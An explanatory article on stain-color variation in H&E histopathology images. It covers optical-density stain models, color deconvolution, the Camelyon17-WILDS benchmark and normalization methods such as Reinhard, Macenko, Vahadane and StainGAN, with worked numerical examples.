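# Random and worst-case stain-color perturbation for histopathology classifiers

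## How stained slides become images, and why color differs between laboratories

Histopathology is the examination of tissue under a microscope to find and grade disease. Most laboratories color the tissue with the same two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Many laboratories now scan the stained slides, and researchers train neural networks on the scans to do some of a pathologist's work, such as finding tumor cells in a lymph node.

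No two laboratories produce quite the same blue and pink, and a network trained on one laboratory's images often does worse on another's, as Tellez, Litjens and colleagues explain in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019). The problem remains in newer networks, and *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026), which tests encoders pretrained on large slide collections, still describes robustness to stain and scanner as an open challenge. One remedy is stain-color perturbation, in which the developer recolors the training images, either at random or in whatever way worsens the network's performance most, so that the network stops relying on one laboratory's colors.

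### From tissue block to label

A technician fixes the tissue in formalin to stop it decaying, embeds it in paraffin wax, and uses a microtome to cut sections a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, which are mounted on glass. The unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so the technician adds two dyes. Hematoxylin binds mainly in the nuclei, and eosin binds to proteins in the cell body, in muscle and in connective tissue. Both dyes absorb light, so a spot looks darker when there is more dye in the light's path.

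A slide scanner shines light through the glass, photographs the section piece by piece and joins the photographs into one image. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical resolution of 240 nanometers per pixel and a typical image size of about 10 gigapixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue.

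A ten-gigapixel slide image is far too large for an ordinary image network to process at once, so the developer cuts it into small squares, called patches, and discards those showing only bare glass. The rest go to a classifier one at a time. A classifier is a function from an image to a label. For tumor detection it usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, above which the patch counts as tumor. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label.

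Laboratories differ at every one of these steps, though only some of the differences are differences of color.

| Step | What differs | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and embedding | Time in formalin, processing routine | Shrinkage and cell shape, and how readily tissue takes up dye |
| Cutting | Section thickness, folds | Thicker sections are darker in both dyes and show more overlapping nuclei |
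| Staining | Dye recipe, age of the dye bath, staining and rinsing times | Almost entirely color |
| Storage | Years on the shelf, exposure to light | Fading, so mostly color |
| Scanner light and sensor | Lamp spectrum, sensor filters, white balance, color processing | Color |
| Scanner optics | Focus, pixel size, sharpening | Sharpness and texture |
| File format | Compression method and strength | Loss of fine color detail, faint block edges |

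The word "almost" is in the staining row because very weak hematoxylin can make the texture inside a nucleus disappear, and recoloring the image afterwards cannot restore it.

Researchers tend to group several of these rows under "stain variation". *FedStain* (2026), for instance, attributes it to staining intensity, scanner illumination and slide preparation. For color methods, it is useful to keep the rows separate. A longer bath in eosin changes the amount of eosin in the tissue, and a method that models dye amounts can imitate that directly. A scanner's color processing changes the image after light has passed through the dyes, so its effect may not match that of any change in dye. Color methods cannot reproduce differences in focus or compression.

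### Training data, test data and how to score a classifier

The training distribution is a probability distribution over pairs of image $x$ and label $y$ that models the source of the training data. The test distribution models the source of the data used to evaluate the classifier. Classical theory assumes that the two distributions are the same, but this assumption fails when the test images come from a new laboratory.

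Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, sort the ways in which it can break by splitting the joint distribution into factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

If $P(x)$ changes, the images look different, as happens with another scanner or staining protocol. If $P(y)$ changes, the share of tumor differs, for example because one hospital sees sicker patients. If $P(y\mid x)$ changes, the same image would get a different label, typically because another pathologist applied different criteria. If $P(x\mid y)$ changes for the tumor class, tumor itself looks different, as late-stage cancer cells can differ from early-stage ones. Recoloring the training images addresses only the first of these changes.

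Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of patches labeled correctly, and it depends on the threshold used to turn scores into labels. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn tumor patch gets a higher score than a randomly drawn normal patch, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is the value expected from guessing.

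A color change can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy without changing its AUC. For example, a classifier might give two tumor patches scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two normal patches scores of 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all four correctly, and its AUC is 1. If a second laboratory's paler stain lowers the scores to 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, the AUC is still 1 because both tumor patches still score higher than both normal ones. But the classifier now labels all four patches normal, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A high AUC at a new hospital therefore does not mean that the old threshold still works there.

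### Normalization, augmentation and two kinds of perturbation

Stain normalization tries to remove these color differences. The developer picks a reference appearance and recolors every image to match it, both in training and in use, so that the classifier doesn't have to generalize across stain variation. However, Tellez and colleagues note that normalization methods sometimes produce colors that deviate from the reference.

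Stain augmentation instead adds color differences. The developer repeatedly recolors the training images at random and leaves the test images unchanged. According to Tellez and colleagues, the range of colors after augmentation should include both the training colors and the test colors. But developers can't check whether it includes the colors of a laboratory whose slides they have never seen. Tellez and colleagues set the ranges by eye in their experiments.

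Random recoloring is one way to perturb an image, and searching for the most harmful recoloring is another. Write $T_\delta(x)$ for patch $x$ after a recoloring with parameters $\delta$, which might be "10% more eosin, 5% less hematoxylin". All the images that such parameters can produce form the perturbation family, and the largest change allowed to each parameter is the budget. Call the set of permitted parameters $\Delta$. With random perturbation the developer minimizes the average loss over draws from $\Delta$; with worst-case perturbation, the largest loss anywhere in it:

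$$\text{random: } \mathbb{E}_{\delta\in\Delta}\big[\ell(f(T_\delta(x)),y)\big] \qquad \text{worst-case: } \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(T_\delta(x)),y)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ the loss, and training averages either quantity over all patches. Suppose that 99 out of 100 recolorings of a patch give a loss of 0.1 and the last gives a loss of 5. The average loss is only 0.149, but the maximum is 5. Random training rarely samples the bad recoloring and gives it little weight, whereas worst-case training uses only that recoloring of the patch until another has a higher loss. Whether that is a good use of training depends on whether any real laboratory produces that color.

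### The Camelyon17-WILDS dataset

Much of the evidence on how classifiers handle slides from laboratories not seen in training comes from one dataset, CAMELYON17. It was created for a public competition on finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The organizers collected slides from five Dutch centers: Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem, University Medical Center Utrecht, and the regional laboratory LabPON. Trained observers outlined the metastases by hand on ten slides per center.

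In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned those 50 slides into a benchmark for testing classifiers on a hospital absent from their training data. They shrank the images by a factor of four in each direction, to roughly one micrometer per pixel, and cut out patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumor if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain at least one pixel of outlined tumor. A normal patch contains no outlined tumor and has tissue in at least a fifth of that central square. A few patches labeled normal may still contain isolated tumor cells, because the outlines are exhaustive for larger metastases but not for isolated cells, according to CAMELYON17's *Downloading the data set*.

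The benchmark numbers the hospitals from 0 to 4 and splits the patches by hospital:

| Part | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 3, 4 | 30 | 302,436 |
| Validation, same hospitals | 0, 3, 4 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Validation, new hospital | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test, new hospital | 2 | 10 | 85,054 |

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reproduces these sizes exactly, using the hospital number stored with each patch in a public copy of the data.

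A classifier trained without any color method reached 93.2% accuracy on the same-hospital validation patches and 70.3% on hospital 2. The first figure is somewhat inflated because those patches come from slides the classifier trained on. Still, most of the gap is due to the change of hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved one slide from hospital 2 into the training set, accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which would be hard to explain if the patches were just difficult.

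Koh and colleagues held out hospital 2 because its patches looked the most distinctive, but they do not name it, and Litjens and colleagues do not say which number belongs to which center. Without the name, we cannot tell whether the training data include slides from the same scanner, because the five centers used only three scanners. Radboud scanned its own slides and those of Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate on one 3DHistech model, while Utrecht used a Hamamatsu and LabPON a Philips. If hospital 2 is Utrecht or LabPON, its scanner cannot appear in the training data, since no other center used it. If it is one of the other three, its scanner must appear, because the training data come from three of the remaining four centers and two of those four used the 3DHistech.

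The first case looks more likely. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, ran CAMELYON patches through Phikon-v2, a pretrained encoder that turns a patch into a list of numbers. Patches from the three centers with the shared scanner formed one cluster, while those from Utrecht and LabPON formed two separate clusters. A hospital chosen for looking different is probably Utrecht or LabPON. If so, the test score reflects the combined effect of a new staining laboratory and a new scanner, which can't be separated using this dataset alone.

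The official score, `acc_avg`, is accuracy averaged over patches. Koh and colleagues kept the number of tumor and normal patches equal within each split, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) describes the same score as a slide-level macro accuracy, which would mean averaging within each slide first. The two can differ because slides with large tumors contribute many more patches. The benchmark's own definition is safer to use.

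Hong also reports `acc_wg`, or worst-group accuracy, without defining the groups. Each slide is most likely a group, which would make `acc_wg` the accuracy on the worst of ten slides. The groups can't be hospitals, because the test set has only one and `acc_wg` would then equal `acc_avg`. They can't be the two classes either, if `acc_avg` is an average over patches. One method in Hong's table has an average of 85.2% and a worst group of 57.6%, so with classes of equal size, the better class would need an accuracy of 112.8%.

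Ten slides is a small sample, however many patches it contains. Koh and colleagues also found that test accuracy varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and asked for ten runs per submission. In *get started*, the WILDS software instructions, the maintainers advise against developing a method on this dataset alone. Results on it are not directly comparable with those of Tellez and colleagues, who used the same 50 slides but trained only on Radboud's and tested on the other four centers.

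The hospitals differ in more than color. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that the training hospitals also differ in cancer stage, with nearly half the patients at one of them in a later stage. But the CAMELYON17 organizers assembled "artificial patients" from individual slides, and in the patient table that Litjens and colleagues published, no center has more than 3 of 20 patients at that stage. Gao and colleagues presumably counted only the patients with outlined slides. The tumors in the benchmark may well differ between hospitals, but any difference reflects how people assembled the dataset at least as much as whom the hospitals treat.

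Gao and colleagues also report that stain color correlates with the label in the training set, so a classifier may learn to use color as a shortcut. Each hospital has equal numbers of tumor and normal patches, so a hospital's overall tint cannot predict the label. The correlation must arise within hospitals, most plausibly from color differences between slides, some of which contain far more tumor than others.

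### From simulated color to a real laboratory

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label for every recoloring in $\Delta$, a small family of color changes. Will it also label slides from a new laboratory correctly?

Robustness to the recolorings in $\Delta$ would carry over to a new laboratory if its images were the old laboratory's images recolored by some member of $\Delta$, and if the robustness held on new tissue as well as on the training patches. This is a reasonable hope, because Koh and colleagues take staining to be the main difference between the CAMELYON hospitals, and cite the finding by Tellez and colleagues that stain augmentation can close the accuracy gap on a variant of this dataset. But the real color change may be larger than the budget allows, or of a kind that the family cannot express, such as a scanner's color processing. The new laboratory may also cut thicker sections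 or focus less sharply, and no setting of the color parameters can reproduce those differences.

Robustness to one kind of image change does not always carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models withstood artificial corruptions of photographs but failed on a different set of photographs, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Researchers can test this directly with tissue slides. Scanning the same glass slides on a second machine changes the scanner while keeping the tissue and dyes fixed, whereas slides from another laboratory also differ in cutting, staining and patients.

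## Describing an image by its stain colors and amounts

To recolor a patch with "10% more eosin", a program first has to work out how much eosin each pixel shows. The pixel holds only red, green and blue values, but dyes absorb light predictably, so a program that knows each dye's color can convert those three values into amounts of the two dyes.

### The Beer-Lambert model

Take light of a single wavelength crossing stained tissue. Every thin layer absorbs a fraction of the light that reaches it, and that fraction is proportional to the amount of dye in the layer. With $z$ for depth, $c$ for the dye's concentration and $a$ for how strongly the dye absorbs at that wavelength,

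$$\frac{dI}{dz} = -a\,c\,I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = I_0\,e^{-a\,c\,d}$$

where $I_0$ is the light entering the tissue and $I$ the light left after thickness $d$. This is the Beer-Lambert law. If the tissue contains both hematoxylin and eosin, the fractions they absorb in each thin layer add up, and so do the exponents:

$$I = I_0\,e^{-(a_H c_H + a_E c_E)\,d}$$

A camera records three channels, and each dye absorbs differently in each of them. Write hematoxylin's three strengths as one column and eosin's as another, and the result is the 3-by-2 stain matrix $W$. The whole pixel is then

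$$I = I_0\,\exp(-W h), \qquad h = (h_H, h_E)$$

with the exponential taken separately in each channel. $I_0$ is now the value of bare glass, usually 255, and $h$ holds the two stain concentrations, which also absorb the thickness of the section. Doubling a column of $W$ and halving the matching concentration would give the same image, so by convention each column has length 1. Hong uses this form too. A column is then a stain vector, which describes only the dye's color, and $h$ describes only the amount.

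Taking the logarithm turns this into a linear equation for the optical density:

$$\mathrm{OD} = -\ln(I/I_0) = W h$$

Here is one pixel worked through, with hematoxylin vector (0.65, 0.70, 0.29), eosin vector (0.07, 0.99, 0.11), and concentrations of 1.0 and 0.5:

$$W h = 1.0\begin{pmatrix}0.65\\0.70\\0.29\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.07\\0.99\\0.11\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.685\\1.195\\0.345\end{pmatrix}$$

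Putting these densities through the exponential and multiplying by 255 gives a purple of about (129, 77, 181).

| Dye in the light's path | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare glass) | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Hematoxylin 1.0 | 133 | 127 | 191 |
| Eosin 0.5 | 246 | 155 | 241 |
| Both | 129 | 77 | 181 |

The green column shows why the effects of dyes don't add in RGB. Hematoxylin alone lowers the green value by 128 and eosin alone lowers it by 100, so adding the two reductions would leave 27. The actual value is 77, because eosin absorbs 39% of the light that reaches it, and hematoxylin has already absorbed half. In optical density, the two contributions of 0.70 and 0.495 add exactly.

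### Color deconvolution with fixed vectors

The two vectors in the example come from Ruifrok and Johnston (2001), who introduced this kind of unmixing in *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*. They measured the optical density of tissue stained with a single dye. For hematoxylin, they got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.08 in red, green and blue, and dividing by the length of that vector gives (0.65, 0.70, 0.29), up to rounding. They did the same for eosin and for DAB, a brown dye that laboratories use to mark specific proteins. The DAB vector is (0.27, 0.57, 0.78).

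With three dyes and three channels the matrix is square, and inverting it gives the amounts directly. For the two dyes of interest here, the published inverse amounts to

$$h_H = 1.88\,\mathrm{OD}_R - 0.07\,\mathrm{OD}_G - 0.60\,\mathrm{OD}_B$$
$$h_E = -1.02\,\mathrm{OD}_R + 1.13\,\mathrm{OD}_G - 0.48\,\mathrm{OD}_B$$

For the example pixel, these formulas give 1.00 and 0.49, and the DAB formula gives 0.01. The small errors come from rounding the matrix to two decimals. An H&E slide contains no DAB, so on real slides the third channel contains whatever the other two vectors can't account for.

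Ruifrok and Johnston define optical density with a base-10 logarithm. Densities and concentrations are then smaller by a factor of 2.303 than with a natural logarithm, but the stain vectors are the same. Thresholds and ranges for these values therefore need rescaling when copied between programs that use different bases.

Ruifrok and Johnston intended users to measure their own stain vectors. Software often reuses the published vectors for any H&E slide, although they describe one laboratory's dyes as recorded by one camera. Suppose another laboratory's hematoxylin vector lies 3.7° closer to the eosin vector, but the tissue contains the same amounts of dye. The example pixel becomes about (134, 74, 183), which is hard to tell from the original by eye. But unmixing it with the fixed matrix gives 0.92 hematoxylin and 0.60 eosin, which overstates the eosin by 20%.

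### Estimating the vectors from the image

In *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis* (2009), Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues proposed getting around this by estimating the two stain vectors from the slide itself, as a step towards recoloring slides to a common appearance. Amounts of dye can't be negative, so in optical-density space every pixel's direction must lie between the two stain vectors. The vectors should therefore sit at the two edges of the cloud of pixels.

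1. Convert each pixel to optical density (base 10) and discard the pale ones, with a density below 0.15. They contain so little dye that their direction is mostly noise.
2. Run a singular value decomposition on the remaining pixels. This finds the perpendicular directions, measured from the origin, along which the pixels extend most.
3. Keep the two leading directions. They span a plane, which should contain both stain vectors.
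4. Project every pixel onto the plane and rescale it to length 1, so that only its color matters and not its darkness.
5. Compute each pixel's angle from the leading direction, and take the 1st and 99th percentiles of these angles. The true minimum and maximum would depend on a few stray pixels.
6. Convert the two extreme angles back into vectors in optical-density space. The vector that absorbs more red light is hematoxylin.
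7. Solve for the concentrations of each pixel. With three equations and two unknowns there is usually no exact solution, so the program takes the closest one, $h = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top\,\mathrm{OD}$.

On the example pixel the last formula gives back exactly 1.0 and 0.5, because the pixel lies in the plane.

Macenko and colleagues tried the method on twelve H&E slides. The estimated vectors formed tight clusters for each dye but varied from slide to slide, and all of them differed from the compromise pair they had picked by hand to suit all twelve. They summarized how strongly a slide is stained by the 99th percentile of each dye's concentration among the pixels where that dye predominates.

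The method's few settings matter. The paper doesn't specify whether the 0.15 threshold applies to the length of the density vector or to each channel. The example pixel's density vector has a length of 0.62 in base 10, well above the threshold, but its blue channel is just under 0.15. A program that requires every channel to pass would therefore discard this ordinary purple pixel.

The edges of the cloud are the true stain vectors only if the image contains some nearly pure hematoxylin and some nearly pure eosin. A small patch of connective tissue with hardly any nuclei has no hematoxylin edge. The algorithm still returns two vectors, but both may represent shades of pink.

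### How many parameters the stain family has

Once a program has $W$ and $h$, it can change them and compute a new image:

$$I' = I_0\,\exp\big(-W'\,(s \odot h)\big)$$

$W'$ is the altered stain matrix, and $s = (s_H, s_E)$ multiplies the two concentrations. A vector of length 1 in three dimensions has two free parameters, like the latitude and longitude of a point on a globe. The two stain vectors therefore have four parameters, and the two multipliers make six. The same six parameters apply to all 9,216 pixels in a Camelyon17-WILDS patch. The earlier example of 5% less hematoxylin and 10% more eosin corresponds to $s_H = 0.95$ and $s_E = 1.10$, which changes the example pixel from (129, 77, 181) to about (132, 76, 182).

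Six parameters are few enough to sample or search quickly. The method's main attraction is that changing them leaves nuclei and cell borders in place, so the label should still be correct. But changing these parameters can't reproduce many of the real differences between laboratories.

On bare glass, where both concentrations are zero, the formula returns $I_0$ whatever the six parameters are, so it can't reproduce a yellow background tint from a scanner. A tint also interferes with the unmixing. Landini warns in *Colour_Deconvolution 2*, the documentation of a widely used plugin, that the method works correctly only on a neutral background. Ruifrok and Johnston avoided the problem by photographing an empty field and using it as $I_0$.

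The scanner's response to light is harder to represent with the six parameters. Ruifrok and Johnston assumed that pixel values were proportional to brightness, and checked that their camera met this to within 2%. But many scanners adjust brightness and contrast before saving the image. If the adjustment is a simple power curve, $I/I_0 \to (I/I_0)^\gamma$, it multiplies every optical density by $\gamma$. This has the same effect as multiplying the amounts of both dyes by $\gamma$, so the six parameters can reproduce it. They can't reproduce an S-shaped contrast curve, because it scales the optical densities of pale and dark pixels by different factors.

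Even a perfect camera departs from the model a little, because each channel covers a band of wavelengths and the Beer-Lambert law holds for one wavelength at a time. For example, a dye with a density of 0.2 in half the band and 2.0 in the other half has a density of 0.74 over the whole channel. Doubling the dye raises this to only 1.07, instead of the 1.48 the law would predict, because the strongly absorbed half was already nearly dark. Real dyes vary less across a band, but their apparent color can still shift slightly as the section gets thicker.

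The stain family also cannot reproduce blur, noise or compression, because it applies the same color formula to each pixel separately. Compression also makes the stain estimates less accurate, which is why the University of Birmingham's *Colour Deconvolution 2* page advises against lossy formats such as JPEG. Dark pixels are affected most, because changing a pixel value from 1 to 2 alters the natural optical density by 0.69, while changing it from 200 to 201 alters it by only 0.005. When Ruifrok and Johnston unmixed tissue with extremely dark DAB and no other dye, the output showed hematoxylin and eosin that weren't there.

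Blood, melanin and other pigments have their own colors, which generally lie outside the plane of the two dyes. Macenko and colleagues show this off-plane remainder, which contains pigment and noise, as a separate image. If a recoloring program keeps the remainder, the pigment may look out of place among the new colors, and if it drops the remainder, brown melanin turns into a mixture of purple and pink.

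A multiplier changes a dye by the same proportion everywhere, but a longer rinse may remove a larger share of the hematoxylin from the cell body than from the nucleus, which changes the contrast between them.

### How much real slides vary

The best public dataset for measuring stain differences is PLISM, which Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) describe in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. They put small samples of 46 human tissues on each of 13 slides, stained each slide with a different H&E recipe, and scanned every slide on seven scanners. This produced 91 slide images, which they aligned and cut into 3,417 groups of matching patches. They also photographed the slides through a microscope with six smartphones.

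The comparison between scanners is less confounded than the one between stainings. Images from different scanners show the same physical section, while images of different stainings show neighboring sections that don't contain exactly the same cells (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026).

Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured stain vectors and intensities on PLISM for *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, which then tests 306 classifiers. They used a variant of Macenko's method and took the 95th percentile of a dye's concentration as its intensity. They left out two recipes that keep the tissue in hematoxylin for about 24 hours, which no clinic would do, leaving 11 stainings and seven scanners. They compared the two dyes' colors by the angle between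 the hematoxylin and eosin vectors. A small angle means the dyes look alike.

| Average standard deviation | Across stainings | Across scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Hematoxylin-eosin angle | 3.7° | 1.9° |
| Hematoxylin intensity | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Eosin intensity | 0.25 | 0.28 |

So the staining recipe mattered more for the angle, and the scanner mattered slightly more for the intensities. An earlier preprint by Schoenpflug and colleagues had the same six numbers with the columns swapped, and concluded that the scanner mattered more for the angle. The journal version is more recent and also more plausible, because Ochi and colleagues had tried 64 recipes and, for each type of hematoxylin, deliberately kept the two with the largest and smallest angles. That selection should produce a large spread of angles across stainings.

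Because of the same selection, 3.7° doesn't estimate how much hospitals differ. The 1.9° figure doesn't cover the range of scanners on the market either, since four of the seven scanners are Hamamatsu models, two are Leica and one is Philips.

The hematoxylin intensity is computed from the image, so a scanner that renders everything darker raises it, even when the slide and its dye are the same. Part of the difference between scanners therefore falls within the stain family.

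Variation in stain amount is also more visible than variation in stain color. PLISM's typical hematoxylin intensities are around 1.6 to 2.1, so a standard deviation of 0.56 is a change of roughly 30%. Increasing hematoxylin by 30% darkens the example pixel from (129, 77, 181) to (106, 63, 166), while moving the hematoxylin vector by 3.7° only changed it to (134, 74, 183).

The angle does not fully describe color, however. The two vectors have four free parameters and the angle is a single number, so a scanner could shift both vectors the same way, tinting the whole image, without changing the angle. Ochi and colleagues found something like this when they analyzed hue, saturation and brightness directly. The device explained more of the variation in hue, and the staining explained more of the variation in saturation and brightness. But their analysis included the smartphones, which differed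 from the slide scanners in hue more than the scanners differed from one another.

Schoenpflug and colleagues measured clinical slides from SurGen, a public collection of colorectal cancer slides, using one slide from each of 738 patients. The angle ranged from 5.1° to 23.6°. They had chosen PLISM settings with angles of 5.0° and 15.9° as examples of very similar and very distinct dyes, so some clinical slides had angles well above the higher example. Hematoxylin intensity ranged from 0.57 to 3.10 and eosin intensity from 0.46 to 2.20.

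### Why the angle depends on the method

Ruifrok and Johnston's fixed vectors are about 39° apart, much farther than the vectors for any SurGen slide. Different dyes and cameras may explain some of the difference, but the measurement method can explain a lot of it. Ruifrok and Johnston measured each dye by itself, while Macenko's method uses the most extreme mixtures in the image.

Suppose the true vectors are 39.4° apart, but even the bluest nuclei contain half as much eosin as hematoxylin, like the example pixel. The estimated hematoxylin vector is then 12.9° away from pure hematoxylin. Suppose also that the pinkest tissue contains a quarter as much hematoxylin as eosin, which moves the eosin estimate by another 7.6°. The estimated angle is then 18.9°, less than half the true one and well inside the SurGen range. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 1st and 99th would generally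 narrow the angle further. The estimate also depends on which tissue is sampled. Schoenpflug and colleagues took the median over ten small areas per slide, and in rare cases adjusted the selection by hand because blood or another artifact had distorted the vectors.

A small angle also makes the concentrations less reliable. When the two vectors are nearly parallel, a little more of one dye looks almost the same as a little more of the other, so noise can make the program confuse them. When the program solves for the concentrations, an error in optical density can grow by a factor of up to $1/(\sqrt{2}\,\sin(\theta/2))$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. This factor is about 2 at 39.4° and about 16 at 5.1°.

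The effect of a 10° range for a stain vector therefore depends on the starting vectors. It would be a modest change to vectors measured on single-dye slides, but on the SurGen slide with the smallest angle between the two stain vectors, turning the hematoxylin vector 10° towards eosin would move it past the eosin vector.

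## Stain normalization

Most classical methods normalize a slide by replacing its stain vectors and concentrations with those of a reference image. The simplest classical method matches overall color statistics without separating the dyes.

### Reinhard's method: matching means and standard deviations

Reinhard normalization comes from photo editing, where it gives one photograph the colors of another.

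1. Convert the image and the reference from RGB to a color space with one channel for lightness and two for color, such as CIELAB. These channels are less correlated than red, green and blue, so the program can adjust them separately.
2. In each channel, compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of both images.
3. Replace every value $c$ in the channel with

$$c' = \frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{src}}}\,(c-\mu_{\text{src}}) + \mu_{\text{ref}}$$

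4. Convert the result back to RGB.

The method can fail because the mean and standard deviation depend on what the image contains as well as on how the laboratory stained it. Suppose half of a patch is bare glass with a lightness of 98 out of 100, and the other half is tissue with a lightness of 60. The mean is 79 and the standard deviation is 19. If the reference shows only tissue, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the formula changes the glass to 70 and the tissue to 50, which makes the tissue too dark even though it already matched the reference.

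Dolezal, Kochanny and colleagues (2024, *Slideflow*) saw the same problem in patches with a lot of glass, where the background turned pink. The usual remedy is to mask out the glass. *A deep learning based multiscale approach to segment cancer area* (2020) computes the statistics from tissue pixels alone and recolors only those pixels. But a mask doesn't help when the tissue itself differs. A patch packed with nuclei is bluer on average than a mixed reference, so matching it to the reference makes it pinker.

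### Macenko's method: swapping the stain matrix

Macenko normalization uses the stain vectors $W$ and concentrations $h$ estimated from the image. It replaces the vectors with those of the reference and rescales each dye so that its 99th percentile matches too:

$$I' = I_0\exp\big(-W_{\text{ref}}\,(r\odot h)\big), \qquad r_H = \frac{P_{99}(h_H^{\text{ref}})}{P_{99}(h_H^{\text{src}})}$$

The eosin factor $r_E$ has the same form. This is the six-parameter recoloring formula from the previous section, and the reference determines the parameters. The program analyzes the reference once and stores its two vectors and two percentiles.

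Take the example pixel (129, 77, 181), with concentrations of 1.0 hematoxylin and 0.5 eosin. For illustration, let the reference vectors be (0.55, 0.76, 0.35) for hematoxylin and (0.20, 0.95, 0.24) for eosin. Let the 99th percentiles be 2.0 and 1.0 in the source slide, and 1.6 and 1.2 in the reference. The factors are then 0.8 and 1.2, and the new optical density is

$$0.8\begin{pmatrix}0.55\\0.76\\0.35\end{pmatrix} + 0.6\begin{pmatrix}0.20\\0.95\\0.24\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.560\\1.178\\0.424\end{pmatrix}$$

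| Stage | Hematoxylin | Eosin | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 1.0 | 0.5 | 129, 77, 181 |
| Reference vectors, original amounts | 1.0 | 0.5 | 133, 74, 159 |
| Reference vectors and rescaled amounts | 0.8 | 0.6 | 146, 79, 167 |

The result is a redder purple.

Some programs standardize brightness first. In *Staining Invariant Features for Improving Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Otálora, Atzori and colleagues (2019) adjust the lightness channel until at least 5% of the pixels are white. That can correct a dim scan if the image includes some glass. In a patch completely covered by tissue, it would turn the palest tissue white and erase the eosin there.

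### Vahadane's method: sparse, non-negative separation

Vahadane normalization differs from Macenko's mainly in how it finds the stain vectors. Ramakrishnan, Anand and Sethi (2019), in *Fast GPU-Enabled Color Normalization for Digital Pathology*, set out the procedure. Put the optical densities of all pixels side by side in a matrix $V$, and their unknown concentrations in a matrix $H$ with one row per dye. Then solve

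$$\min_{W\ge 0,\;H\ge 0}\ \lVert V-WH\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{2}\lVert H_j\rVert_1$$

with each column of $W$ kept at length 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first term measures how badly the two dyes reproduce the image. The second adds up all the dye used, and penalizes mixtures, on the assumption that most pixels show a structure that takes up mainly one dye.

With the original vectors, the example pixel needs 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 units of dye. If the hematoxylin vector pointed at the pixel's purple, 1.42 units of hematoxylin alone would be enough. The penalty therefore pulls the vectors towards common tissue colors, whereas Macenko's method uses the extremes.

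The minimum has no closed-form solution, so the program approaches it iteratively. It then uses $W$ to compute the concentrations and substitutes the reference vectors and percentiles, much as in Macenko's method.

Macenko and colleagues had criticized earlier, non-sparse versions of this factorization for converging inconsistently with only three color channels. In one case, researchers had to manipulate the data to avoid getting two purple vectors. Vahadane's penalty narrows the range of solutions, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues still found that a few very dark nuclei or a large pale background could make the estimate unstable. The program also sometimes returned the two dyes in the wrong order, which gives nuclei the eosin color from the reference and connective tissue the hematoxylin color.

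Their corrected version identifies hematoxylin by comparing the difference between red and blue in the two vectors, where the original compared only blue. Using prior knowledge of what H&E vectors look like is another safeguard, and *Appearance normalization of histology slides* reports that it made the estimates more stable.

### Networks that recolor images

Tellez and colleagues trained a network to undo artificial recoloring. They took 500,000 patches from Radboud slides of several organs and changed the hue, saturation and brightness so strongly that some patches became almost gray. The network learned to reconstruct each original patch from its recolored version by minimizing the mean squared difference between its output and the original. The method needs no labels, and it uses the Radboud patches together as the reference instead of a single image.

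The network shrinks the patch through five layers, then enlarges it through five more. Extra connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half so that the output isn't blurred. Tellez and colleagues suggest that the network learns which color each tissue structure usually has, because a nearly gray patch contains little information about its original color. If so, it may also give unusual tissue the usual color. They argue that the network can also normalize slides from other laboratories, but this depends on whether the range of artificial colors includes the real ones.

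StainGAN instead learns from real images from two laboratories, and doesn't need both to have imaged the same tissue. One network recolors images from laboratory A to look like laboratory B's, and another does the reverse. Two more networks are trained to distinguish recolored images from real ones, which pushes the recoloring networks towards realistic output. An additional loss penalizes differences between an original image and the result of recoloring it from A to B and back.

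These losses don't guarantee that the recolored image preserves every nucleus. If laboratory B's training patches contain more tumor than laboratory A's, the network can lower its loss by making normal tissue look more like tumor. Requiring the second network to recover the original image limits such changes, but doesn't penalize those it can reverse.

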